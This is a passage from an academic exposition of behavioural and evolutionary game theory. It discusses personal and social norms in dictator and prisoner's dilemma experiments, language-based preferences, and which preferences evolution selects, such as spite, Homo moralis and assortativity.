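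The ratings fit the puzzling dictator games well. Participants rated keeping everything in the standard game as much less appropriate than keeping everything in a game that also allowed taking, and much less appropriate than leaving the game. Once taking is possible, giving nothing lowers the moral term less, so fewer people give. Krupka and Weber also compared a standard game, in which the dictator starts with $10, with one in which both players start with $5 and the dictator may give or take. Dictators were more generous in the second game, and participants rated taking as less appropriate than not giving. This second finding is less certain, because Capraro and colleagues list four other experiments in which a "take" frame did not make dictators more generous.

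Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov tried to derive the norm from the game itself. Their 2020 formula has the same shape,

utility = v(own payoff) + φ × η(action),

but η comes from a calculation instead of a survey. Each player is dissatisfied to the extent that they could have received more in some other outcome, and the most appropriate outcome is the one with the least total dissatisfaction. In the donation game, suppose each player compares their payoff with the best one available, which is 3. Mutual cooperation leaves each player 1 short, a total of 2. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator is 4 short and the defector lacks nothing, a total of 4. Mutual defection leaves each 3 short, a total of 6. Cooperation is therefore the norm, and nobody had to be asked.

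In Capraro and Perc's own formula, the standard belongs to the individual:

utility = v(own payoff) + μ × P(action).

P is how right the person thinks the action is, and μ is how much they care about doing what they think is right. Two people in the same society have the same N but may have different values of P. Capraro and colleagues give the example of a vegan choosing between a $5 steak and a $10 vegan meal. The vegan may believe that most people would approve of the steak and still buy the vegan meal.

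To measure P, researchers ask people how right they personally think each action is. They can't pay people for accurate ratings, because they have no correct answer to check the ratings against. They then use the ratings and the monetary payoffs in a regression to predict choices, and the coefficient on the ratings estimates the average μ.

### When a norm-follower cooperates

If a player values money at its face value, cooperating in the donation game, at a cost of 1, changes their utility by

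μ × [P(cooperate) − P(defect)] − 1,

so they cooperate if μ times the difference in rightness is greater than 1. For any other cost, c replaces the 1. Suppose a person rates cooperating at +1 and defecting at −1. The difference is 2, and the person cooperates if μ is above 1/2. If a change of wording reduces the difference to 0.5, μ has to be above 2. Someone with a μ of 1 would then cooperate under the first description and defect under the second, with no change in the payoffs.

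The condition doesn't include the benefit to the other player, which is 3 in this game. An altruist with α = 0.1 defects at a benefit of 3 but cooperates if it rises to 30. A norm-follower responds to the larger benefit only if it makes cooperating seem more right. The condition is also the same whether the other player cooperates or defects, unless the norm-follower thinks it is right to cooperate only with cooperators. In that case P depends on the other player's choice, and two such people may face the same coordination problem as two people who dislike inequality.

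Capraro and Rand's data suggest roughly how often the condition holds. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 10 cents or give them up so that the other player received 20. In a separate sample, 80.7 per cent said cooperating was morally right, but only about 35 per cent of the players cooperated. If the players' opinions were similar, most people who thought cooperation was right did not care enough about doing right to pay 10 cents for it. Cooperating also lowers a player's material payoff, so the evolution of norm-following needs its own explanation.

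### Personal norms or social norms?

Capraro and Perc's case for personal norms begins with anonymous games, where nobody can see a player's choice and judge it, so other people's opinions should matter little. Arthur Schram and Gary Charness tested this in 2015 by giving dictators in a dictator game advice from third parties about what they ought to do. The advice made the dictators more generous only when their choices were public. In a 2020 study by Dimant, van Kleef and Shalvi, telling people what others approved of or did had no effect on whether they lied for their own benefit.

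Prompting people to consult their own standards seems to work better. In 2019 Capraro and four co-authors asked participants, before a dictator game, what they personally thought was the morally right thing to do. This increased giving, and the effect carried over into a prisoner's dilemma that followed. The same question also increased crowdsourced donations to real humanitarian organisations by 44 per cent. When Capraro and Perc reviewed the field in 2021, this was the only study of the technique with consequences outside the laboratory, and they doubted that such effects would last indefinitely.

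Capraro and Rand compared the effect of wording in the trade-off game with that of a descriptive norm. Before choosing, participants saw the choices of five earlier players. When four of the five had chosen equality, 65.9 per cent of participants chose it if it was described as the nice option and 11.7 per cent if it was not. When four of the five had chosen the larger total, 53.6 and 16.2 per cent chose equality. The earlier players' choices therefore had some effect, but the description of the options had a much larger one.

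It is less clear that the description works through personal norms. Capraro and Rand chose the wording to signal which option was appropriate, and a participant may take "nice" as a sign of what the experimenter or other people approve of. In their 2018 paper, they called perceived morality an injunctive norm, but Capraro and Perc later counted the same experiments as evidence for personal norms.

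Other results favour a mixture. Nudging the injunctive norm had an effect similar to nudging the personal norm in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trade-off game. When the experimenters made the two norms conflict in the trade-off game, some people followed one and some the other. In 2021, Catola and colleagues found that personal norms predicted contributions to a public good better than social norms did, while Zvonimir Bašić and Eugenio Verrina found that both kinds influenced behaviour in dictator and ultimatum games. Bašić and Verrina therefore put both into the formula:

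utility = v(own payoff) + γ × S(action) + δ × P(action),

where S is the injunctive norm and γ and δ are the weights on the two norms. This seems the better reading of the evidence. Personal norms add something that the earlier formulas missed, but the experiments give little reason to leave social norms out.

In the stag hunt, neither kind of norm may matter much. Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos (2020) had people play the game, then measured their moral preferences with the trade-off game. Beforehand, the researchers saw reasons to expect either result. Hunting stag might be less of a moral matter than cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma because it involves no sacrifice, but it also maximises total welfare, which a utilitarian would consider right. They found that cooperation depended mainly on a preference for efficiency. The moral term may therefore belong mainly in games where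 doing right requires a sacrifice.

### Can a moral term fit anything?

If a modeller can choose P after seeing what people did, the formula can explain any choice and so has no content. Whether someone gives the money away or keeps it, the modeller can say that the choice must have seemed right to that person.

The usual reply is that researchers measure norms separately from choices. Capraro and Rand asked 369 people who were not playing the trade-off game to read its instructions and say which option was morally right. When the instructions called equality nice, 76.8 per cent said equality, and when they called the larger total nice, 86.4 per cent said the larger total. The judgements could have stayed the same, but they reversed along with the choices, as the formula requires. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues found a similar match in the ultimatum game in 2017. Responders were more willing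 to refuse an offer when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff", and people rated reducing the payoff as morally worse, although both phrases describe the same act.

Researchers can also measure how much a person cares about norms without involving money for others. In a task Kimbrough and Vostroknutov introduced in 2016, participants guide a stick figure past five traffic lights, each of which turns red as the figure approaches and green after five seconds. Every second of waiting costs the participant money, and there is no penalty for walking through a red light. People who waited longer gave more in the dictator game, contributed more to public goods and rejected more offers in the ultimatum game. Their own ultimatum offers were not significantly higher, which fits the idea that offers are partly strategic.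 It is hard to see how a formula based on payoffs would predict that people who wait longer at an imaginary light are also more generous.

These measurements resolve the crude form of the objection, but part of it remains. When the same people rate actions and choose between them, they may call an action appropriate because they want to take it. Capraro and Rand raise this problem about earlier research, and it is a good reason to prefer experiments that change the wording and measure the effect. Researchers also have to collect new ratings for every game and set of instructions, because changing a single word can change P. Capraro and Perc's formula therefore links people's moral judgements to their actions but doesn't predict the judgements.

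Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's formula predicts which outcomes people consider appropriate, but it gets some cases wrong. It always rates an outcome as more appropriate if it is better for some people and worse for nobody, because that outcome involves less dissatisfaction. But some people refuse to tell a lie that would benefit everyone, and many choose to give three people 13 cents each rather than 15, 13 and 23 cents when the instructions call equality nice. This formula needs the least information, but the one that currently covers these cases requires a survey each time.

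Another difficulty is how supporters of the hypothesis treat correlations. People who tell the truth when a lie would benefit both players also tend to give in the dictator game and cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and Capraro and Perc take this as a sign of a common motive to do right. They acknowledge that they know of no direct test of personal norms in the sender-receiver game. But Chapman and colleagues reported in 2018 that eight standard measures of unselfishness fell into three clusters, for altruism, punishment and dislike of inequality, with almost no connection between the clusters. Capraro and colleagues reply that morality may have several dimensions, so that one person thinks it right to give and another thinks it right to punish. This is plausible, but if correlated behaviour supports the hypothesis and uncorrelated behaviour is compatible with it, correlations can't test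 it unless researchers measure the separate norms first.

### Preferences over descriptions

If renaming an option changes what people choose, utility might depend on how the option is described. For this reason, Capraro and colleagues expect economics to move from outcome-based to language-based preferences. They build on language-based games, which Adam Bjorndahl, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass introduced in 2013.

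To set up such a game, a modeller first chooses a language, meaning a set of sentences about whatever matters to the players, such as who cooperates and what each player expects. A complete and consistent set of these sentences describes a situation, and each player's utility depends on the situation. If the sentences only state who does what, the result is an ordinary game. Moral preferences are another special case, in which the utility of a sentence reflects the moral value of the act it describes. "I cheat" and "I choose B" can then have different utilities even if they lead to the same payoffs. In an experiment that Mieth, Buchner and Bell published in 2021, people cooperated at different rates depending on whether the options in a prisoner's dilemma were "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or A and B.

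The language can also include beliefs. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass describe two players who hate to live up to low expectations. Suppose a player in the donation game loses 2 units of utility by defecting when the other player was sure they would defect. Defecting is then worth 1 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of 0 against a defector, so cooperating is better in both cases. If the other player was not sure, defecting is better as usual.

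This game has no Nash equilibrium, even if the players can choose at random. In an equilibrium, each player's beliefs about the other are correct. A player who was certain to defect would therefore face someone who was sure of it and would prefer to cooperate, while a player who might cooperate would face someone who was unsure and would prefer to defect. The problem comes from the coarse language, which distinguishes only between being sure and not being sure, so utility jumps between the two. Coarse language is realistic in other settings. For example, a shopper who thinks in price ranges may treat $59.98 and $59.99 as the same price but $60 as a higher one.

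Language-based models are strictly more general than models with a moral term, so the worry that they can fit anything is even stronger. Capraro and colleagues knew of no econometric study that had measured how much behaviour such models explain. They suggested using sentiment analysis, a technique from computational linguistics that scores text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). A modeller could score the description of each option and add the score to the monetary payoff. The scores would come from the words alone, before anyone had made a choice or judgement, so the model's predictions could be wrong.

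## Which preferences survive when others can see them?

An agent whose preferences lead it to give up payoff can still come out ahead if others know its preferences and treat it differently because of them. The underlying point, which the economist Thomas Schelling made in 1960, is that a person can gain by being committed to an action they would otherwise have no reason to carry out.

Suppose a thief can take 2 units from a victim, who can then retaliate. Retaliation reduces the victim's payoff by 1 and the thief's by 3. A victim who cares only about their own payoff won't retaliate, because the 2 units are gone either way, so the thief takes them. A vengeful victim would retaliate, leaving the victim with −3 and the thief with −1. A thief who knows this leaves the vengeful person alone, and that person loses nothing. Güth (1995) showed in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative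 Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* that mutants with an incentive to answer harm with harm can do better than others, even though retaliation cannot undo the damage.

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, applied similar reasoning to conscience. His model concerns situations in which people do better if they can commit to actions that will later seem unattractive, and a conscience is one way to do that. A blush may embarrass a liar by giving away the lie, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage where people need to trust each other.

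### How indirect evolution works

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned this idea into a formal method, which Güth later named the indirect evolutionary approach. Individuals inherit a preference or copy it from someone successful. They meet in random pairs, and in the basic version each sees the other's preference. They then play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they value it, given by the effective payoff matrix. The payoffs of the original game determine which preferences become more common. Modellers usually assume that behaviour adjusts much faster than preferences, so players reach an equilibrium before the mix of preferences changes.

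The test for stability is the same for preferences as for strategies. Residents with fixed strategies do the same thing whoever they meet, but residents who have preferences and can see a mutant's preferences may treat the mutant differently than they treat each other. A mutant preference can therefore raise its owner's payoff by changing what the residents do.

### Spite at a shared lake

Alger illustrates this with two people who fish in the same lake. If one exerts effort x and the other exerts effort y, the first earns

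w(x, y) = (m + ky)x − x².

Here m is the basic return to effort, x² is the cost of effort, and k measures how the other person's effort changes the return to one's own. Alger sets m = 10 and k = −1/2. Because k is negative, each person's fishing leaves less for the other.

A selfish fisher who expects the other to exert effort y does best by exerting 5 − y/4. When two selfish fishers meet, both exert 4 and earn 16. A mutant with a degree of altruism of −1/2 is spiteful and values its own payoff minus half of the other's. Its best reply is 5 − y/8. When the other fishes more, the mutant cuts back less than a selfish fisher would, because its own fishing also lowers the other's payoff.

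| Pair | Efforts | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish fishers | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Spiteful and selfish | 140/31 (4.52) and 120/31 (3.87) | 16.02 and 14.98 |
| Two spiteful fishers | 4.44 and 4.44 | 14.81 and 14.81 |

When spiteful fishers are rare, they nearly always meet selfish ones and earn 16.02, while selfish fishers mostly meet each other and earn 16. Spite therefore invades, but it doesn't take over, because spiteful fishers do badly against each other. Based on the payoffs in the table, they earn more than selfish fishers only while they make up less than about 13 per cent of the population.

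The gain comes entirely from the selfish fisher's response. If the selfish fisher had stayed at 4, the spiteful one's effort of 4.52 would have earned 15.73, which is 0.27 less than a selfish fisher gets. But the selfish fisher cuts back to 3.87, which adds 0.29 to the spiteful one's earnings.

### The stable degree of altruism

A spite of −1/2 is too strong to be stable, but a milder one is stable. Helmut Bester and Werner Güth studied payoffs of this form in 1998, allowing degrees of altruism between 0 and 1. In 2000, Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov extended the analysis to negative values. They found that exactly one degree of altruism is stable:

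α = k/(2 − k).

The formula can be derived in a few steps. A resident with degree of altruism α who faces an effort of x replies with

y = [m + k(1 + α)x]/2,

so each extra unit of effort by a mutant changes the resident's effort by k(1 + α)/2. A mutant's payoff is highest when a small change in its effort x no longer helps, which means that

m + ky − 2x + kx × k(1 + α)/2 = 0.

The first three terms are the effect of the mutant's effort on its own payoff if the resident doesn't react. The last term is the effect of the resident's reaction. The mutant, however, chooses its effort according to its own preference. If its degree of altruism is β, it stops where

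m + ky − 2x + βky = 0.

The two conditions agree if βy = k(1 + α)x/2. A mutant with this β exerts the effort that earns it the most, although it isn't trying to maximise its payoff. The resident preference is stable only if no mutant does better than a resident, so the best β must be α itself. Both players then exert the same effort, and the condition becomes α = k(1 + α)/2, which gives α = k/(2 − k).

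At the lake, the evolutionarily stable value is −0.2, so everyone is slightly spiteful. Each fisher exerts an effort of about 4.17 and earns 15.63, less than the 16 that each would earn if all were selfish. A selfish mutant still can't invade, because it would reduce its effort to 3.95 and earn only 15.58.

If k is +1/2, each person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in a joint project, and the stable degree of altruism is +1/3. With m still at 10, selfish partners would exert 6.67 and earn 44.4 each, while partners with the stable degree of altruism would exert 7.5 and earn 46.9 each. Their best joint outcome is to exert 10 and earn 50 each, so selection moves them less than halfway from the selfish outcome to the best one. At k = 0, neither person's effort affects the return to the other's, so neither reacts to the other, and selfishness is stable.

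Alger and Jörgen Weibull extended the rule to any game with smooth payoffs and a single equilibrium for each pair. A stable degree of altruism must be positive if efforts reinforce each other, negative if they substitute for each other and zero if they do neither. Selection can therefore favour spite even when effort is beneficial. For example, if one person's contribution to a public good makes the other's less valuable, someone known to contribute little gives the other more reason to contribute.

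### Why pure self-interest is rarely stable

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, explain why results like these are so common. A disposition affects its owner's payoff directly, through the owner's own actions, and indirectly, through the actions of others. A selfish player is already at the top of the payoff curve, where the curve is flat, so a small departure from selfishness directly lowers the payoff very little, but the effect of the other player's reaction need not be so small.

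In the lake example, a fisher with a spite of −0.1 loses 0.011 directly and gains 0.054 from the selfish fisher's response. At −0.5, the direct loss is about 24 times as large, but the indirect gain is only about five times as large. In a companion paper, Heifetz and colleagues proved that in almost every game with smooth payoffs, and for almost every family of distortions, some amount of distortion benefits the player who has it.

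A stability test shows only that a population stays in a state once it reaches it. Heifetz and colleagues also prove that the whole population converges on a single type if all types are present at the start and types that earn more grow faster. Their proof requires that each pair has a unique equilibrium, and that repeatedly removing types that always do worse than some other type leaves only one.

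The surviving disposition need not involve other people. In one application, Heifetz and colleagues keep the lake example's payoff formula but let players misjudge the basic return to effort, m. An optimistic type takes over whether k is positive or negative. At the lake, it believes that m is 10.53 instead of 10, and in the joint project, 10.91. An optimist works harder than is good for them, but others respond in ways that help the optimist. Altruism has the same effect in the joint project, as does spite at the lake. Selection favours a commitment to more effort, and concern for others is only one of the traits that can provide it.

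### Learning preferences from behaviour

Players may not need to see each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues note that if each player keeps replying to the other's last action, their actions converge on the equilibrium they would have reached had they known each other's preferences from the start. Suppose the selfish and the spiteful fisher both begin with an effort of 4. The spiteful fisher raises its effort to 4.5, the selfish one replies with 3.875, and after one more round each is within a hundredth of the efforts in the table.

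Biologists had independently studied such exchanges as negotiation. In a model by John McNamara and colleagues, individuals inherit a rule for responding to a partner's effort, and their payoff depends on the efforts they settle on. Alger points out that the best reply of an altruistic or spiteful player in the lake game is a rule of the same form. Erol Akçay and colleagues connected the two literatures in 2009 with a model in which negotiating players have the preference

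utility = own payoff × (other's payoff)^β.

The exponent β, which cannot be negative, measures concern for the other player. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, which resembles the formula for ordinary altruism. As with altruism, if efforts reinforce each other, a population with the stable β exerts more effort than one playing the evolutionarily stable strategy.

These results all depend on players adjusting to one another. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton object that indirect evolutionary models artificially restrict the available strategies by assuming that agents always play a Nash equilibrium given their preferences. In the lake example, if the residents exerted 4 whoever they met, a spiteful mutant would exert 4.5 and earn 15.75. It could not invade, because that is less than the residents'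 16. The resident facing it would earn 15, slightly more than the 14.98 it gets by giving way. The spiteful fisher's commitment therefore succeeds only against a selfish fisher that isn't also committed.

### Games with two choices

The smooth-payoff results don't apply to the donation game, in which players can only cooperate or defect. A slight concern for others also changes nothing in that game, since a selfish player defects whatever the other player's preferences are.

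In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) studied games of this kind. Each player has its own Q between 0 and 1, which is the weight it puts on the other player's payoff in Szabó and Szolnoki's matrix. The players know each other's weights exactly and always play a Nash equilibrium of the game with these weighted payoffs. The simulations start with 10,000 selfish players, and one newborn in a thousand gets a random new weight.

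Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection, while T goes to a defector who meets a cooperator and S to that cooperator. A player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if

Q > (T − R)/(T − S),

and prefers to cooperate with a defector if

Q > (P − S)/(T − S).

These thresholds define four types. Players above both always cooperate, and players below both always defect. Those above only the first are conditional cooperators, who answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Those above only the second do the reverse, and Salahshour and Couzin call them conditional defectors.

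In their prisoner's dilemma, T is 5, P is 1 and S is 0. If R is 4.5, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2, so players with a weight between these values are conditional cooperators. If R is below 4, the first threshold is higher than the second, so there can be no conditional cooperators, and defectors take over.

Cooperation evolves when R is above 4, but the population cycles between strategies. Conditional cooperators sometimes fail to cooperate with each other, so unconditional cooperators earn more and become more common. Defectors then multiply by exploiting them. Conditional cooperators regain the advantage because they cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Placing the players on a lattice weakens the cycles but hardly changes the amount of cooperation.

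Salahshour and Couzin conclude that such agents solve all the known strategic problems of two-player, two-strategy games, but in their results for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation evolves only if R + P is greater than T + S. Under this condition, a player gains less by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, so one player's cooperation reduces what the other gives up by cooperating. This condition is the two-choice version of a positive k. In the donation game, R + P and T + S are both 2 and the two thresholds are equal, so a simple weight on the other's payoff cannot produce conditional cooperation.

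Cooperation is easier in the stag hunt, where the whole population evolves to cooperate. Salahshour and Couzin also examine the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel but will shovel if the other won't. The population evolves just enough concern for others to cooperate unconditionally. This result depends on which equilibrium people are assumed to play. If they settle on an equilibrium in which one shovels and the other doesn't, rather than choosing at random, conditional defectors take over. The model also excludes negative weights, so it can't show whether spite would spread in this game, where one driver's shovelling makes the other's less worthwhile.

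### When any preference can appear

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya removed the restriction to a single formula and let mutants have any preferences over the outcomes of a game with finitely many choices. They found that if players can see each other's preferences, a population can be stable only if it plays efficiently, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if both players used it.

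The reason is the "secret handshake", which Arthur Robson described in 1990. A mutant copies the residents' behaviour when it meets them, so it earns what they earn, but it earns more when it meets another mutant. In the donation game, players who dislike being ahead enough (g above 1/4) can do this. They defect against selfish players and earn 0, as the selfish do, but can cooperate with each other and earn 2.

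Once these conditional cooperators are common, they earn 2 from each other, while a selfish mutant earns 0 from them. But altruists who cooperate with everyone also earn 2 in this population, so their numbers can drift upwards. If altruists come to exceed two thirds of the population, a selfish player earns more than 2 on average and can return.

This seems to conflict with the spiteful lake, where the stable population earns less than it could. The results differ because the modellers allow different mutants. Suppose a mutant fisher only wants to match the other's effort. Against the spiteful residents, it exerts 4.17 and earns 15.63, the same as they do. Two such mutants could each exert 3.33, earn 16.67 and spread. Alger's analysis excludes this mutant because its preference is not a weighted sum of payoffs, and because a pair of them could match at any level, so their equilibrium isn't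 unique. The spite of −0.2 is therefore stable only against other degrees of altruism and spite.

Efficiency is also harder to secure when players have different roles, such as buyer and seller. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) models each role as a separate population. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must still be one where no player can gain without another losing. With two populations, such an outcome is stable if every player would also lose by deviating alone. With three or more, this condition is not enough, because mutants in several populations can deviate together and gain.

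### Faking

When a visible preference brings an advantage, others have a reason to imitate its signs. If conditional cooperators recognise each other by an honest expression, a selfish mutant with the same expression receives their cooperation and defects. It earns 3 from every encounter, while they earn 2 from each other. Larry Samuelson raised this objection in 2001. He and Robson later argued that blushes and tightened lips, and their connection to feelings, are also products of evolution. A theory that assumes this connection is therefore incomplete until it also explains how signals and responses to them evolve.

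*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) takes a first step towards such a theory. In its model, each individual inherits a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication, and a higher level reduces fitness more. This may be because a larger brain uses more energy, or because learning to deceive takes time away from learning other skills. When two individuals of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other.

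In this model, the deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses the best reply to that false belief. The only limit is that the deceiver can't induce a choice the victim wouldn't want to make under any belief. If the deception fails, or if both people have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

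Heller and Mohlin prove that, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, only efficient play can be stable. They also work out when it is stable in games where players can punish a deviator by holding them below the efficient payoff. The gain from deviating must be smaller than what they call the effective cost of deception. This is the smallest value obtained by dividing the cost of each higher cognitive level by its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level.

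In the donation game, defecting against a cooperator gains 1. Suppose a higher level lowers a player's payoff by 0.6 and lets the player deceive half the time. A deceiver then gains 0.5 on average and loses 0.6, so deception does not spread. The effective cost is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, which exceeds the gain of 1. If the higher level lowers the payoff by only 0.4, the effective cost is 0.8, and deceivers invade. Universal defection still isn't stable, because mutants using the secret handshake can invade it. Heller and Mohlin's results imply that a prisoner's dilemma has no stable state when the effective cost of deception is below the gain from defecting.

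Visible moral preferences can survive even when others can fake them, as long as the burden of faking is large enough compared with what a cheat can gain. In the stable states, everyone has the lowest level of sophistication, so nobody deceives anyone.

Heller and Mohlin's model is less convincing as an explanation of why preferences are visible. It assumes that people of equal sophistication see each other's preferences perfectly, which is much of what Samuelson questioned. Heller and Mohlin acknowledge how heavily their results depend on this assumption. They also treat deceiving others and seeing through deception as a single ability, so the model can't include people who are good at one and bad at the other.

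### How much has to be visible?

If nobody can see anyone's preferences and pairs form at random, only Nash equilibria of the original game can be stable, which rules out cooperation in the donation game. But Tu and Juang give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable whenever players have any chance, however small, of observing each other's preferences. Suppose this chance is 1 per cent in the donation game, and mutants cooperate only when they recognise another mutant. Two mutants then earn 0.02 on average from each other, while everyone else earns 0, and this is enough for the mutants to spread.

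But these glimpses, however rare, are completely accurate. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that if a signal reveals almost nothing about the other player's preferences, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, no matter how often players receive the signal. In a strict equilibrium, a player who deviates alone always ends up worse off. Mutual defection in the donation game is strict, so a population of defectors remains stable even when signals are frequent, provided they are almost uninformative.

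## Which preferences survive when they are hidden?

A visible preference benefits its holder because other people respond to it. The spiteful fisher at the lake does better only because the selfish one cuts back. When preferences are hidden, people may still know how common each type is and adjust to the average, but they can't treat one partner differently from another. A rare type hardly changes that average, so its preference affects its payoff only through its own choices. The choices with the highest payoff are the ones a selfish agent would make.

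In the lake example, selfish fishers who can't recognise a mutant keep exerting an effort of 4, so a spite or altruism of 1/2 lowers the mutant's own payoff by 0.25. In the donation game, conditional cooperators lose their advantage because they can't tell which partners would cooperate in return.

Two papers proved theorems based on this reasoning. In both, players know the mix of types in the population and choose what is best for them given that mix (a Bayesian Nash equilibrium). Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that selfish agents withstand the entry of other types in large populations. The result may fail in small populations, where a single mutant can noticeably change what the residents expect. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, found that a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in payoffs,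 and that every strict equilibrium is stable. In the stag hunt, both hunting stag and hunting hare are strict equilibria, so the result does not determine which one a population will play when preferences are hidden.

Selection can remove a preference only if the preference changes behaviour. An altruist with α = 0.1 defects in the donation game and earns what a selfish agent earns, so its share of the population can drift. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull call such types behavioural alikes. Selfish agents therefore do better than any rare type that isn't their behavioural alike.

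### Meeting one's own type

The analysis so far assumes that pairs form at random, so two mutants almost never meet while mutants are rare. In many settings they meet quite often. Assortativity, r, is the probability that a type meets its own type as its share of the population goes to zero. Biologists call it relatedness. If r is the same whatever the mix of types, a mutant meets another mutant with probability r + (1 − r)ε, where ε is the mutants' share, and a resident meets a mutant with probability (1 − r)ε. With r = 1/2 and mutants at 1 per cent of the population, these probabilities are 50.5 and 0.5 per cent.

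This can happen without individuals recognising each other, as it does among siblings. Suppose each child takes its preference from one parent, chosen by a coin toss. A child with a rare preference almost certainly has one parent who has it and one who doesn't, so a full sibling has it with probability 1/2. A half-sibling also has it with probability 1/2 if the shared parent has the preference, but almost never if the shared parent is the other one. The two cases are equally likely, so r is 1/4 for half-siblings.

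Alger and Weibull (2012) derived these values and several others in their working paper *Homo Moralis*. If children copy a parent with probability p and otherwise copy a random adult, r between full siblings is p²/2, because their preferences are connected only if both learned at home. At p = 0.8, r is 0.32. Among business partners who learned their values at school, r equals the share of partnerships that are between former schoolmates. Limited migration has a similar effect. If young men learn how to behave on a hunt from their own community and few of them move away, a hunter with an unusual attitude will often have a partner who grew up with the same one.

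In each of these cases, people both pass on their preferences and interact locally. *Evolution and Kantian morality* (Alger and Weibull, 2016) gives an example in which a mutation appears on one of many islands and affects each islander there with probability 0.3. As the number of islands grows, the mutants' share of the whole population goes to zero. But since people play only with others from their island, a mutant's partner is still a mutant with probability 0.3.

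### Homo moralis and its theorem

With positive assortativity, selfishness is no longer the safe preference. Alger and Weibull found that a different type takes its place, which they named *Homo moralis*. For two players, its utility is

utility = (1 − κ)·w(x, y) + κ·w(x, x).

Here x is what the agent does, y is what the other player does, and w is the agent's own payoff or fitness. The first part is what the agent actually earns. The second, the universalised payoff, is what it would earn if the other player acted as it does. The degree of morality, κ, is the weight on the second part. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while one with κ = 1 always does what would be best for everyone if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull call this extreme *Homo kantiensis*, after Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could will to be universal laws.

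Alger and Weibull (2013), in the published version of *Homo Moralis*, proved that the stable degree of morality equals the assortativity of the matching process:

κ = r.

Alger and Weibull had already proved a converse in the 2012 working paper, and their 2016 paper extends both results to groups of any size. *Homo moralis* with κ = r is stable against every type that isn't its behavioural alike. A preference is unstable if it leads residents to act in a way this *Homo moralis* would not. When r is zero, this *Homo moralis* is purely selfish.

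The theorem applies to an infinite population playing a symmetric game with private preferences. Players must reach a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and payoffs and utilities must change continuously with what the players do. The set of strategies must also have no gaps, so in a game with two choices, players must be able to choose at random with any probability. Within these limits, Alger and Weibull place almost no restriction on the mutants' preferences. The studies of visible preferences that fix a formula and vary only its parameter are much less general.

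The idea behind the proof is short. Suppose the residents all do x and a few mutants do z. A mutant meets a resident with probability 1 − r and another mutant with probability r, so its average fitness is

(1 − r)·w(z, x) + r·w(z, z).

When mutants are vanishingly rare, a mutant's payoff from playing z against residents who play x equals the utility that *Homo moralis* with κ = r gets from playing z against x. A population of *Homo moralis* in equilibrium already plays the action that maximizes this payoff, so a mutant that does anything else earns less, and one that does the same earns the same. By continuity, the comparison also holds when mutants make up a small positive share of the population. Conversely, if the residents play an action that *Homo moralis* would reject, some other action yields a higher payoff, and a mutant that always plays it invades.

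Alger and Weibull stress that this isn't group selection, because the residents don't do what is best for themselves as a group. For example, when siblings (r = 1/2) fish at the lake, *Homo moralis* exerts an effort of 3.64 and earns 16.53. Both siblings would earn 16.67 if they exerted 3.33, but mutants who exert 3.67 could invade a population that did so, since they would earn 16.81 on average. No mutant can earn more than 16.53 against *Homo moralis*. A selfish mutant exerts 4.04 and earns 16.32.

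In a larger group, a *Homo moralis* asks what it would earn if each other member independently switched to its own action with probability κ. (This version assumes that each of a mutant's companions is a mutant independently of the others.) In a four-member public goods game where the pot is doubled and split equally, each unit contributed returns 1/2 to the contributor. The hypothetical switches by the other three members add an expected 3κ/2, so the agent contributes if κ is above 1/3.

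The economist Theodore Bergstrom had reached part of this result in 1995, in a model of games between siblings who inherit strategies instead of preferences. The surviving strategies looked Kantian under asexual reproduction, where siblings are copies of one another, and "semi-Kantian" under sexual reproduction with recessive genes. These cases correspond to κ = 1 and κ = 1/2. The theorem also resembles the biologist William Hamilton's 1964 rule that a gene for helping spreads if the benefit, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the cost. Alger argues that the analysis of preferences adds to Hamilton's work because it covers games with several equilibria and allows any continuous preference as a rival.

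### Morality compared with altruism

In the donation game, an agent who cooperates loses 1 whatever the other player does. *Homo moralis* counts this loss in full, but also counts, with weight κ, the 3 it would receive if the other player did the same. Cooperating therefore changes its utility by 3κ − 1, so it cooperates if κ is above 1/3. The threshold for an altruist's α is also 1/3, because the altruist counts the other player's gain with weight α, and in this game that gain is also 3.

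Since the stable κ equals r, full siblings should cooperate in this game and half-siblings should not. Alger and Weibull emphasise that any positive assortativity makes selfish agents unstable in many games. In the donation game, however, an r below the threshold does not make them unstable, because *Homo moralis* with a κ of 0.2, for example, defects just as a selfish agent does.

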